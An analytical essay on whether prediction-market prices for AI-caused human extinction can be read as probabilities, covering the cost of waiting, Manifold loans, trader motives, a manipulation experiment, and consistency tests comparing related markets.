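Whether the price is too low or too high depends on the real risk and the deadline. If the risk of extinction over three years is 20%, profit-seekers will still sell at any price above 11%, so the market price is bound to be too low. If the risk is 1%, a price of 10% can persist, ten times too high. The 2100 deadline is so distant that a price of 14% could persist whether the real risk was 1% or 60%. People who say that such prices must be underestimates assume that NO buyers are patient, but few should be for a return of 0.2% a year. A commenter on Kendiukhov's list of AI doom markets calls them "mana-weighted polls", which seems a fair description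 of prices that traders set for reasons other than profit.

### Loans and interest

In 2026, the three largest prediction markets discussed here all reduce the cost of waiting for a question to resolve in some way. On Manifold, every user can claim an interest-free loan each day, worth 1% to 3% of the value of her open positions. Manifold takes the money back when the question resolves.

A trader who buys NO in Dillard's market for M$0.86 can borrow back 1% of her stake a day, and so recover all of it in about 100 days. In 2100 she gets M$1, repays the loan and keeps M$0.14. If AI kills everyone first, nobody will collect the debt. She therefore gives up only a few weeks' use of her mana. If mana earns 4% elsewhere, the loans lower the market price above which NO is worth buying from 94% to about 9%.

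But Manifold caps an ordinary user's total loans at 100% of her equity, meaning the value of her positions minus what she already owes, and caps loans on any one market at 5% of her equity. Once she reaches the total limit, a loan against a NO share that runs until 2100 takes up credit she could have used for a market that resolves sooner. The user with M$121,000 had reached that limit and complained of having no way to invest in a three-year market with a return of more than 5%. Subscribers can also take out margin loans, but those cost 0.03% a day, or 11.6% a year with compounding, far more than the 0.2% this bet earns.

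The blog post *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* makes the more basic criticism that a fair bet is a bad deal for anyone who is at all impatient, even with loans. Loans only change the timing of payments, and the trader always pays first and borrows later. The post considers a very impatient trader, who values each day 1% less than the one before, betting M$100 on a fair coin toss a week away. The bet is worth −M$6.8 to her without loans and −M$6.6 with loans of 1% a day. If Manifold instead paid 1% a day in interest, the bet would be worth −M$0.07.

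Manifold tried paying 5% annual interest in January 2026 but soon dropped it. According to the announcement, users were creating fake markets to collect the payments, and the return of daily loans had made interest less necessary. Some users disagreed, and one argued that a cap on total loans, without interest to offset it, would drive people into short-term markets.

Changes of this kind can move prices by themselves. The UFO question had about five years left to run when its price shifted in late 2024, while traders were guessing whether Manifold would bring back an earlier loan scheme. One trader was dismayed that the shift had so little to do with new evidence about UFOs.

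The real-money exchanges pay interest on some or all open positions. Kalshi pays eligible American customers 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, provided they keep an average of at least $250 on the exchange. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on 13 political questions, such as who will win the 2028 presidential election and whether Xi Jinping will leave office before 2027. Both can change their rates at any time, so a trader who plans to hold a position for decades can't count on the current rate.

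Paying interest seems to help with ordinary questions. In Maresca's simulations, it recovered about 83% of the accuracy that markets lost by lasting two years instead of four days. Traders put 62% of their wealth into the market, up from 17%. He notes that real traders may still prefer shares or bonds, partly because exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, not its purchase price.

On an extinction question, paying traders interest would probably do harm. If Kalshi listed a question for 2100 and kept paying 3.5% while money elsewhere earned 4%, a trader who spent the interest on more NO shares, at an unchanged price, would find NO worth buying whenever YES was above about 30%. Without interest, that threshold is 94%. On a three-year question, interest would lower the threshold from 11% to 1.4%. If Kalshi matched the 4%, the threshold would be zero. Traders would then lose nothing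 by waiting, so every profit-seeker would buy NO at any price, and YES would fall to zero as if extinction were impossible. The price of YES can stay above zero partly because traders give up returns elsewhere while they wait for a distant deadline.

### Disasters that people survive

A price can be wrong even if money loses only part of its value. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war after which a dollar buys half of what it does now. A YES share pays a dollar if the war happens, so its average purchasing power is 5 cents. A dollar in cash has an average purchasing power of 95 cents, because it would also lose half its value in a war. A trader should therefore pay about 5.3 cents for a YES share, even though the chance of war is 10%.

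Traders may disagree on how much a dollar would buy. An Australian who expects her own government to keep functioning after a nuclear war might have plenty of use for a payout, but not in American dollars. So two people who agree on the risk could be willing to pay quite different prices for YES.

The bias can also make the price too high. A bad but limited disaster would leave many people poor and badly in need of any money that still had value. People might pay more than 10 cents beforehand for a share that pays a dollar after such a disaster, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Nobody can insure themselves against extinction this way, so people have no such reason to overpay in a market on extinction.

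The collapse of an exchange is a different case, because cash held elsewhere keeps its value. Suppose an exchange has a 10% chance of failing and lists a question on whether it will fail. If it would pay half of what it owed after failing, YES is worth 5 cents. NO pays in full if the exchange survives, so it is worth 90 cents. Traders will buy NO only when it costs less than that, which is when YES costs more than 10 cents. Any YES price from 5 to 10 cents can last, because traders wouldn't profit from buying either side. If the exchange would pay nothing after failing, YES is worth nothing, as it is for extinction, even though people would survive the exchange's failure.

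## If profit does not set the price, what does?

Anyone who wanted only a payout in 2100 should have ignored Dillard's market, yet 814 traders had put M$4.2 million through it by June 2026. Some may not have done the calculation, but most probably wanted something other than the final payout, and what the price means depends on what they wanted.

### Why people trade anyway

Many traders are probably just giving their opinion. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% buys NO when the market price is 14% and would buy YES if it were 2%. She would also tell a friend in private that the risk is about 5%, and she would trade again if she read something that changed her mind.

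Other traders may want to show where they stand. Someone who wants to be seen taking the danger seriously buys YES at any price, and someone who finds the idea ridiculous buys NO. Manifold shows traders' positions to other users. Showing a view by buying YES costs more, because YES shares can never pay out to someone who holds them to the end. These traders buy only one side, and they don't sell when the news goes against them.

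Under the pricing formula, the worried camp can move the price further with the same amount of mana. In the earlier example of a pool with 860 YES and 140 NO shares, raising the price from 14% to 19% costs about M$28, but lowering it from 14% to 9% costs about M$243. Two camps that kept spending equal amounts, a little at a time, would pull the price towards 50%, even if nobody in either camp believed the risk was close to that.

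Some people may care more about the market's price than about their own reputation, because outsiders quote it. A campaigner for regulation would like it to be higher, and an investor in an AI company might like it to be lower. The economists Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) note in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that politicians have sometimes bet on themselves in the hope of looking more likely to win. Such a trade would probably be large and sudden, with no news to explain it, and the trader wouldn't try to get a good price. The trader would also have reason to make it just before a journalist or a committee looked at the market.

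Other traders do want a profit, and they try to make it by reselling shares to each other. One who buys YES at M$0.14 and sells it at M$0.20 makes 43% without waiting for 2100. She only has to predict what other people will pay next month, so she needs no view on extinction. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared this kind of investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Manifold encourages this trading by ranking users on their monthly earnings. Resale was the only way traders could profit from Yudkowsky's question, because he planned to cancel it.

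Traders can keep reselling a share only if somebody at the end wants it for its own sake. If everyone knew that all the other traders were only hoping to resell, nobody would buy YES on the last day, so nobody would buy it the day before, and so on back to the present. Speculators can therefore speed up the effect of other people's opinions but can't replace those opinions. For example, if a laboratory reports an alarming result, a speculator buys YES before worried people do, then sells it to them.

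Speculation should produce short holding periods and a lot of repeat trading. The figures in Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which lists Dillard's markets, average about M$5,200 per trader. That seems like more than 814 people would trade if each stated a view only once. But a few heavy traders could account for most of the trading, as could bots, which Rasooly and Rozzi say conduct a large portion of the trading on Manifold.

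### How such a market differs from a poll

The commenter who called these markets "mana-weighted polls" was referring to questions such as Kendiukhov's "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?", where nobody could survive to collect on the right answer. The description fits Dillard's market slightly less well, because its NO holders may collect in 2100.

Such a poll can be very small. Another of Kendiukhov's markets, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, had nine traders in May 2026, and Anthropic led with 55%. When Kendiukhov opened the market, he wrote that he would choose Anthropic if he had to name one organisation. The 13 leading answers added up to more than 350%. The title allows for more than one organisation, but under the rules the market resolves to the one whose system was most responsible.

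People on Manifold come across the question and trade if they disagree with the price strongly enough to bother. Someone who thinks 14% is about right may not trade, which leaves no record of their opinion. A pollster would choose a population, such as AI researchers or the American public, and sample it at random, so that people with little interest in the question were as likely to be reached as people with a strong interest.

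Manifold's users are also an unusual group. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an informal survey whose respondents were heavily male and mostly lived in the United States. Most said they were aligned with or interested in the rationalist movement, an online intellectual community where people have worried about AI for many years. The survey may itself suffer from self-selection.

A simple poll counts each person once, but a market gives far more weight to someone who stakes M$10,000 than to someone who stakes M$10. At the time of Rasooly and Rozzi's study, anyone could buy M$100 for a dollar. The pricing formula treats ten trades by one person the same as one trade each by ten people. Traders also see the current price before they trade, whereas a careful pollster would not tell people how others had answered.

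Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) suggest in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that giving more weight to richer traders may improve the forecast if accurate forecasters grow richer over time. On Manifold, though, people have earned their mana, and so their extra weight, on questions about elections and basketball.

### Do play-money traders answer in good faith?

Defenders of these prices usually argue that the missing payout hardly matters because the markets use play money. People have little to gain by misstating their views, so most will say what they think. A real-money market might even be worse, because it would attract professionals who sold YES only because it could never pay.

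Some traders clearly reason about the world rather than the payout. One trader in the market on extinction by 2030 multiplied together five Metaculus forecasts, starting with the chance of early human-level AI, and got 3.6%. He then argued the true figure should be higher because the five events would tend to happen together.

But play-money traders care about winning. Rasooly and Rozzi quote a successful Manifold user who called doing well there "somewhat of a badge of honour". During their study, users could also turn M$100 into a dollar for a charity of their choice. In April 2024 Manifold announced that it would cut this rate by 90%, but gave users a short period to donate at the old rate. Over the following week, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold.

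Traders will also use private knowledge when a question can be settled. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* is about a market that predicted a public statement on extinction risk by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It quotes a warning that many AI markets on Manifold are "heavily insider traded". Yudkowsky's objection to Manifold's question about AI killing more than 5% of humans also concerned who could be paid.

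Play money doesn't guarantee sincerity. The better argument for good faith is that people who know they can't be paid have one less reason to misstate their beliefs. But they may still want to make a point or move the price, and they have no expected payout to lose by doing so.

A researcher could test this by privately asking a random selection of traders for their probabilities and comparing the answers with their trades. If the price is 14%, the defence is right if people who hold NO mostly say 3% or 5% and people who hold YES mostly say 20% or 40%. It is wrong if many of the YES holders say 5%. Trading records could also help, because sincere traders should sometimes switch sides when the price passes their own estimate, while people trading to make a point should not.

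The change in the donation rate was another natural experiment. Traders who held NO shares for their value in mana had a good reason to sell them that week and donate the proceeds, which would have raised the price of YES, while those who held them to express an opinion could keep them. If prices on distant extinction questions barely moved, most holders were probably not treating their shares as an investment. The price of the UFO question shifted when traders expected a change in the loan scheme, which suggests that at least some holders on distant questions do treat their shares as an investment.

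### What 14% says about a divided crowd

Even if every trader is sincere, it is unclear what the price measures. Suppose ten traders have equal amounts of mana. Nine think the risk is 5% and one thinks it is 95%. Their average estimate is 14%, which none of them believes. The market price depends on how much each is willing to stake.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2006) assumes that traders care only about their average winnings, that each has a fixed budget, and that none is big enough to move the price alone. Each trader therefore spends their whole budget on the side that looks underpriced. At a price of 14%, a trader who thinks the probability is 15% spends as much on YES as a trader with the same budget who is certain of it.

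Suppose these traders have M$1,000 between them, enough to buy 1,000 pairs of YES and NO shares. At a price of 14%, the 1,000 YES shares cost M$140 and the 1,000 NO shares cost M$860, so they all sell only if 14% of the mana belongs to people who want YES. In general, the price settles where it equals the fraction of mana held by people whose estimates are above it. For the ten traders, that price is 10%. If the pessimist had three times as much mana as each of the others, the price would be 3/12, or 25%.

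This allows a wide range of average beliefs. At a price of 14%, 86% of the mana belongs to people who think the risk is below 14%, but they could all believe 0% or all believe 13.9%. The other 14% belongs to people who think the risk is higher, and they could believe 14.1% or 100%. The average is therefore at least about 0.14 × 0.14, or 2%, and at most about 0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 1, or 26%. For any price p, the limits are p² and 2p − p². Manski shows that the price stays the same if traders look at it and move their own estimates part of the way towards it.

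Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that people don't stake everything they have on a slight disagreement. They model traders as maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, so losing half of it is as bad as doubling it is good. At price p, a trader with wealth w who believes q buys w(q − p) / p(1 − p) YES shares, or the equivalent in NO if the number is negative. She therefore stakes more the further her belief is from the price. Buyers and sellers balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. For the ten traders, that price would be 14%, or 27.5% if the pessimist had three times as much mana as each of the others.

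Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's model a worst case, and they have some evidence for this. On the eve of the 2004 American election, a contract on President Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of people expected him to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried a range of assumptions about how beliefs were distributed and how people felt about risk. The average estimate of Bush's chance of winning that fitted both figures was always between 54% and 59%.

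That was a price near the middle of the scale, where they expect the match to be best. They warn that the match may be worse for prices close to 0 or 1 and for crowds whose beliefs vary widely. A price of 14% on a question where some people say 1% and others say 90% comes close to meeting both conditions.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls Manski's paper "something of a red herring". The post argues that supporters never claimed the price was the average belief, only that it was a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best. For elections this is a strong answer, because anyone can compare past prices with past results. Supporters of an extinction market have no such record, so they have to rely on what can be inferred about the traders from the price.

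Neither model applies to that purpose as it stands, because both assume that YES holders collect if the event happens. Traders who knew they would be dead if YES won would buy only NO, so both models would give a price of zero. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assume that the event affects a trader's wealth only through her bet, whereas extinction would make everything she owns worthless. Neither model includes the cost of waiting.

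The models are still useful if traders behave as though YES could pay out. If they bet according to their honest opinions, and bet more when they disagree more with the price, the price should be close to their average belief, weighted by mana. If they instead bet a fixed sum on their own side however high or low the price is, it equals the share of mana spent on YES. A price of 14% would then mean that 14% of the mana was spent on YES, whether the worried traders put the risk at 20% or at 99%.

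In ordinary markets, other traders can correct for partisan betting. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of fans who bet on the Boston Red Sox baseball team out of loyalty. The price stays accurate as long as enough other people bet against the team because that bet has become cheap. In a market that ends in 2100, people who want only the payout have no reason to bet against partisans at any price between 0% and 94%.

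### How long a pushed price stays pushed

Rasooly and Rozzi measured how well Manifold's traders correct a price that someone has moved for no reason. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each of 817 markets to one of three groups. In one group they bought YES until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought NO until it fell by five, and they left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

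The bets opened a ten-point gap between the YES group and the NO group. The gap narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. More than half of the effect of these meaningless bets therefore remained after two months, although the margin of error is wide, from about 30% to 80%. If Dillard's market behaved like the average one, a bet that moved it from 14% to 19% would leave it at nearly 17% two months later.

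Some markets recovered faster than others.

| Feature of the market | Gap closed after a week, with the feature | Gap closed after a week, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

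Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the usual 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also caution that they could not assign these features at random, so something else about busy markets might explain the faster recovery.

A repeat of the experiment used real money in 110 of Manifold's sweepstakes markets, moving prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Among markets with some recent trading, 43% of the resulting gap had closed by the end, compared with 51% in the play-money version. Real money doesn't seem to have made traders much better at reversing the price changes.

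None of the 817 markets was like Dillard's, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would not resolve by the end of 2025. They did so because other platforms have few such questions, but they remark that questions that take very long to resolve may be easier to manipulate. There is more reason to expect this for extinction, because the traders who normally correct a manipulated price do it for the payout. Without a payout, only people with sincere opinions, rival campaigners and speculators who expected the price to return to its earlier level would have a motive to step in.

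Disagreement among traders should also make a push on the price last longer. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, only about 40% of a push ever disappeared. When all the simulated traders shared one belief, the price was much harder to move.

Dillard's market, however, has 814 traders, while the average market in the experiment had 27 and the largest had 300. The experiment also skipped any market that would have cost more than M$200 to move by five points. Dillard's probably costs more to move and has more people ready to respond. But Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that an expensive push would last longer in a very large market, because other traders would have to spend more to undo it and might mistake it for a sign of inside knowledge.

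Traders in Dillard's market can also look up an outside estimate, which seemed to help in the experiment. lbiii's nearly identical question on Metaculus stood at 2% in late 2025. Yet Dillard's market was still at 14% the following June, so either its traders disagree with the Metaculus forecasters or few of them care enough about the gap to close it.

Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because they made only one bet in each market. A campaigner could buy again every time the price fell back.

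## Which tests of a price need no outcome?

The probability that AI wipes out everyone is 14% in Dillard's market, but the probability that it reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people is 2% on Metaculus. We can tell that these conflict without waiting until 2100, because extinction would also leave fewer than 5,000 people and so can't be the more likely of the two.

### Two prices for one event

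A closer match is the pair of Manifold questions on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. Around the start of 2025, user Martin Randall's question stood at 5% and Yudkowsky's at 13%. Whatever the right probability was, at least one price was off by 4 points or more. The same reasoning applies to any two prices on one event, since at least one must be off by at least half the gap between them. Also, 13% is 2.6 times 5%, so at least one price was too high or too low by a factor of at least √2.6, or about 1.6.

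This test works only if the questions match. These two are about the same event and have the same deadline. Even if some traders took one deadline to include the whole of 2030, the extra year would raise a 5% risk only to about 6%. Yudkowsky's plan to cancel his question early may explain some of the gap, but anyone who reads both prices as probabilities is still wrong about at least one.

If two markets on the same election had different prices, a trader could buy YES at 5 cents in one and NO at 87 cents in the other, and collect a dollar for her 92 cents whatever the result. Nobody can collect on YES in an extinction market, which is one reason such price gaps last.

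A contradiction between two prices doesn't show which one to distrust. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and of winning by at least 5% at 50%. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the right figures are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong. Similarly, averaging the two Manifold prices to get 9% would make Randall's price less accurate if the true risk was 3%.

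We can check a price against a related one. Around the same time, traders on another Manifold question put the chance of human extinction at 32% if somebody built superintelligent AI by 2030. If only superintelligence could kill everyone that soon, a 13% risk of extinction implies a 41% chance of superintelligence by 2030, and a 5% risk implies 16%. Someone who found 41% far too high would have a reason to prefer Randall's price.

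The half-gap rule also assumes that the evidence supports a single number. If the evidence allows any probability from 1% to 14%, as some defenders of subjective probability would accept, two different prices in that range don't prove that anyone made a mistake. This defence is more convincing for a disagreement between Manifold and Metaculus than for one between two pages of the same website, where traders can see both prices.

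### Contradiction or different question?

An event cannot be more probable than another event it requires. Scrooge McDuck, the Manifold user who complained that extinction prices trade like opinion polls, created a series of questions on how many people an AI disaster would kill before 2029. Scrooge McDuck wanted something easier to prove wrong, and expected death tolls to follow a power law, with large disasters much rarer than small ones. Around the start of 2025, the prices were 56% for at least 10,000 deaths and 55% for at least 1,000. These prices contradict each other, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. But the contradiction proves only that at least one price was off by half a point or more, and each market had fewer than 15 traders.

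In a more serious case, a Manifold trader noticed in about 2023 that the site's question on extinction from any cause by 2030 had a lower price than Randall's question, which covers only extinction by AI. He blamed the lack of a payout and the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than the broader event that contains it. The two prices contradict each other if "wipe out humanity" in Randall's question means killing everyone, but they could be consistent if traders also count a disaster with a few survivors.

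In March 2025, Manifold's question on whether AI would kill more than 5% of humans within three months, at some point before 2030, stood at 5%, and only seven people had traded on it. Killing everyone in under five years would almost inevitably involve killing more than 5% in some three-month stretch, so this price is incompatible with the 13% on Yudkowsky's question. It is compatible with Randall's 5% only if a disaster that kills more than 5% of people is practically certain to kill the rest.

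Differences in the questions' terms can explain other gaps that look much worse. In February 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* gave 3% for a million deaths by 2030. About a year earlier, another Manifold question had given 32% for AI causing a million deaths before 2030. The 32% question also counts $100 billion of damage and cases where people misuse AI, while the 3% question excludes disasters whose operators knew the risks and ignored them. The 3% price for a million deaths can also be consistent with a 5% price for human extinction, because those questions' terms differ too.

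Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* stood at 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. Traders predict what probability a poll of experts in 2100 will say people should have given, in 2023, to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. The 38% may be consistent with the 14% for extinction by 2100, even though it is much higher, because it also covers fates worse than extinction and depends on the views of future experts, who may include superintelligences.

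The hardest case to classify is a Manifold trader's calculation, which multiplied five Metaculus forecasts to get a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade. The forecasts were 50% for an early form of human-level AI by the start of 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of that, 50% for a bad transition to a world with superintelligence, 75% that an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would go on to kill 95%, and 40% for extinction after that. At the time, jzima's question stood at only 1.4% for extinction from any cause by 2100.

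The chain omits the probability that a bad transition kills a tenth of humanity. Metaculus defined a good transition as one in which widely held moral ideals guide the future, so a bad one needn't kill anybody. If only 39% of bad transitions killed a tenth of humanity, the product would drop to 1.4%. But bad transitions by 2030 would then account for the whole century's forecast risk, leaving none for nuclear war or disease. The forecasts were therefore hard to reconcile, even if they weren't strictly contradictory.

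More recent forecasts are more consistent. In November 2025, Metaculus gave 35% for the population falling by a tenth within five years at some point before 2100. A month earlier, it gave 27% for AI being the cause of a global catastrophe. Around the start of the year, it gave 50% for such an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of people. It also gave 22% for extinction after a fall that large. These four forecasts multiply to 1.0%, and jzima's question also stood at 1%. The agreement depends heavily on the 22%, which comes from 44 forecasters and covers disasters of every kind. An AI that had killed 95% of people might well kill the rest. Replacing the 22% with 80% raises the product to 3.8%, which again contradicts the 1% on jzima's question.

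The 2% on lbiii's question is compatible with the 1% on jzima's, even though lbiii's covers only AI, because the two questions would resolve differently if a few thousand people survived. Rounding could also account for most of the difference.

Conditional prices also limit the overall probability. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* priced lbiii's event at 34% if AI caused an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 and 8% if it didn't. Since one or the other must happen, the overall probability has to lie between 8% and 34%. The price was 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if nobody does. It was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't.

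The only value within all of these ranges is 13%. It fits only if traders are certain that nobody will shut down a power-seeking system and that revenue will keep doubling, so any doubt about either would make the prices contradict one another. None of the ranges includes Metaculus's 2%. But the page has only two traders, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

### Prices for different deadlines

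Around the start of 2025, Manifold's questions on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood between 12% and 13%. Yudkowsky's question, with a 2030 deadline, stood at 13%. Together, these prices imply that practically all the danger falls before 2030 and almost none in the 120 years after.

Someone could believe this if they expected people to build superintelligent AI soon, and expected it either to kill everyone at once or to be permanently harmless. With Randall's 5% for 2030, the belief is less extreme, with a further 8% risk between 2030 and 2060 and almost none after that. But traders who gave the deadline little thought would produce the same flat row of prices. If they traded on a general feeling about AI risk, questions about 2060 and 2150 would end up at the same price.

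Another Metaculus question, on when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300, helps to tell these explanations apart. In November 2025, jzima's page showed a median answer of July 2046 from 71 forecasters, with the middle half of the distribution running from July 2033 to 2084. On that timing, a 14% risk by 2100 would include only about 4% by the middle of 2033. Randall's 5% by 2030 is a little high by this standard, and 13% is several times too high. The forecasters also put a quarter of the risk after 2084, while the Manifold prices implied almost none after that date.

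### How much should a price move?

A forecaster can also be inconsistent over time. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows how to look for this without knowing the outcome or the right forecast. The paper measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

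Suppose a forecaster states the chance of two heads as two fair coins are tossed one after the other. Her forecast starts at 25%, where the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, her forecast drops to 0%, and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The average of 0.0625 and 0.3125 is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

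When a forecast changes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − p′). A rational forecaster who expected her forecast to rise or fall would already have changed it, so p − p′ is zero on average, and so is the product.

A price of 14% has an uncertainty of 0.12, so the squared price changes in Dillard's market should add up to about 0.12 before it is settled. About 48 changes of five percentage points each would reach that total. A price that keeps moving up and down without getting closer to 0% or 100% will exceed it, which suggests that traders are overreacting or forgetting what they knew.

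Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by close to the expected amount, after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. So a market can pass the test, at least when bettors get paid the same day.

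The test is weak for a single extinction market because a rational forecaster's total movement will sometimes be far above the average. Under the simplest version of Augenblick and Rabin's argument, total movement must be 20 times the starting uncertainty before one can reject rationality with 95% confidence. For a starting price of 14%, that means movement of 2.4, or more than 900 changes of five percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin also show that no single series of forecasts can fail the test by moving too little.

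Noise is a further problem, because a random error with variance σ² in each reading of a price adds 2σ² to the measured movement at every step. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which uses the test on AI agents, points out that this can make a rational agent appear to overreact. If Dillard's price varied randomly by about one point around what traders really thought, the noise in daily readings would use up the entire 0.12 in 20 months. Augenblick and Rabin say noise this large is arguably a fault in its own right, and it is one for someone who wants to quote the price.

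Extinction also introduces a bias, because nobody would be alive to record the final jump to 100%. If a price drifts from 13% to zero in tiny steps over five quiet years, its movement is close to zero, but the uncertainty falls by 0.11. The two are equal on average only when the average includes the histories in which everyone dies. Survivors should therefore expect movement to be smaller than the fall in uncertainty, even if the price is rational. Too much movement would count against the price more heavily than it would in an election market.

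### Falling as the deadline approaches

Another test is whether the price drifts down as the deadline approaches. Suppose a question starts at 13% and the danger is the same every year. People then have an 87% chance of surviving the whole period and a 93.3% chance (√0.87) of surviving each half. If they are alive halfway through and have learned nothing else, the price should be about 6.7%.

The danger may not be constant. If it doubles every year because AI systems become more powerful, the price should hardly fall at first.

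| Years passed out of five | Constant danger | Danger doubles every year | Danger halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 12.6% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 11.8% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 0.4% |

If the danger is constant, the price on Yudkowsky's question should have fallen from 13% at the start of 2025 to about 8.6% by early October 2026, and the price on Randall's from 5% to 3.3%. A price that stays at 13% until the last few months is hard to defend on any of these assumptions, unless the news has been bad.

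The test is almost uninformative by itself on a question about 2100, because constant danger would have lowered a price of 13% by only a quarter of a point between the start of 2025 and June 2026. But if nearly all the risk fell before 2030, as the prices for different deadlines implied, the 2100 price should have fallen nearly as fast as the 2030 one, to about 9.4%. According to Accrue's *Markets by James Dillard*, the 2100 price was actually 14%. Either bad news had added between four and five points, or traders had never believed what their prices implied about timing.

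### Reacting to news

The 2100 price rose only from about 13% to 14% over those 17 months, even though AI systems became far more capable and some were involved in real incidents. In forecasting, for example, language models had generally done worse than people until 2024, according to Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), but Yuan and colleagues describe them in 2026 as competitive with human experts.

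A reliable price can stay flat while AI advances, because only surprises should move it. Traders who already expected rapid progress in 2025 had no reason to buy when it arrived. Good and bad news can also cancel out, as when a more capable system raises the risk and evidence that its developers can control it lowers the risk again. Two readings 17 months apart also don't show that the price was flat in between, since it could have gone to 20% and come back.

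Augenblick and Rabin's equality gives a rough idea of how surprising the small change is. If a movement of 0.11 were spread evenly over 75 years, the typical change in 17 months would be 4.7 points. Assuming that changes follow a bell curve, a change of one point or less would have about a one in six chance. If traders expected to learn the answer within 20 years, the typical change would be 9 points and the chance about one in eleven. Neither chance is small enough to show that the price is unreliable. The true chances are also higher, because part of the expected movement is the jump to 100% if extinction happens, which nobody would be alive to observe.

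*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes people's tendency to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The price in a market like this could move too much after every alarming headline but barely move after a real breakthrough. These two errors might offset each other in the overall measure of movement.

A sharper test would compare the price with related prices on the day of an announcement. Suppose a laboratory releases a new system, and traders raise the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 20% to 30% but leave the price of extinction by 2030 at 5%. If extinction that soon requires superintelligence, they must also have cut their estimate of the risk given superintelligence from 25% to 17%. That would make sense if the announcement included a major advance in safety. If it was only about capability, they probably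 weren't thinking about the extinction question.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

These tests are more useful if forecasters who pass them are also right more often. Paleka and colleagues investigated this with language models, which can answer thousands of related questions. They used ten checks, including that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both P and Q. To measure how badly a model failed, they calculated the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against its answers.

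They then compared these failures with the models' Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. On 242 questions from Manifold and Metaculus, the overall correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was 0.62 or 0.85, depending on how they measured inconsistency. On 1,000 questions based on news articles, it was 0.49 or 0.66.

The correlation varied widely between checks. It was as high as 0.92 for the check on conditional probabilities. For the simplest check, on an event and its opposite, it was about 0.6 on questions from forecasting sites but negative on questions from the news. Comparing two extinction prices for the same event is more like the simple checks, while the calculation with superintelligence and the 32% price is closer to the conditional check, which worked best.

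Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested only a few models, and that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge also correlated with accuracy, though less strongly than consistency did, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing contradictions from a model's forecasts would make them more accurate. They adjusted the model's answers until nobody could profit from betting one against another. This improved its results on the consistency checks they had corrected for, but didn't reliably improve its results on other checks or its Brier score, a measure of accuracy. They note that a model can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

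Yuan and colleagues had more success reconciling the forecasts of a language model that could search the news, which they tested on 1,587 questions. Moving its answers to the nearest consistent set improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. Prompting a language model to reconcile the answers, without training it for the task, removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. Their method, which trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling the forecasts, improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. Someone who sees prices of 5% and 13% for the same event would probably learn more from the traders' arguments than from any formula for combining the prices, but most people trade without leaving a comment.

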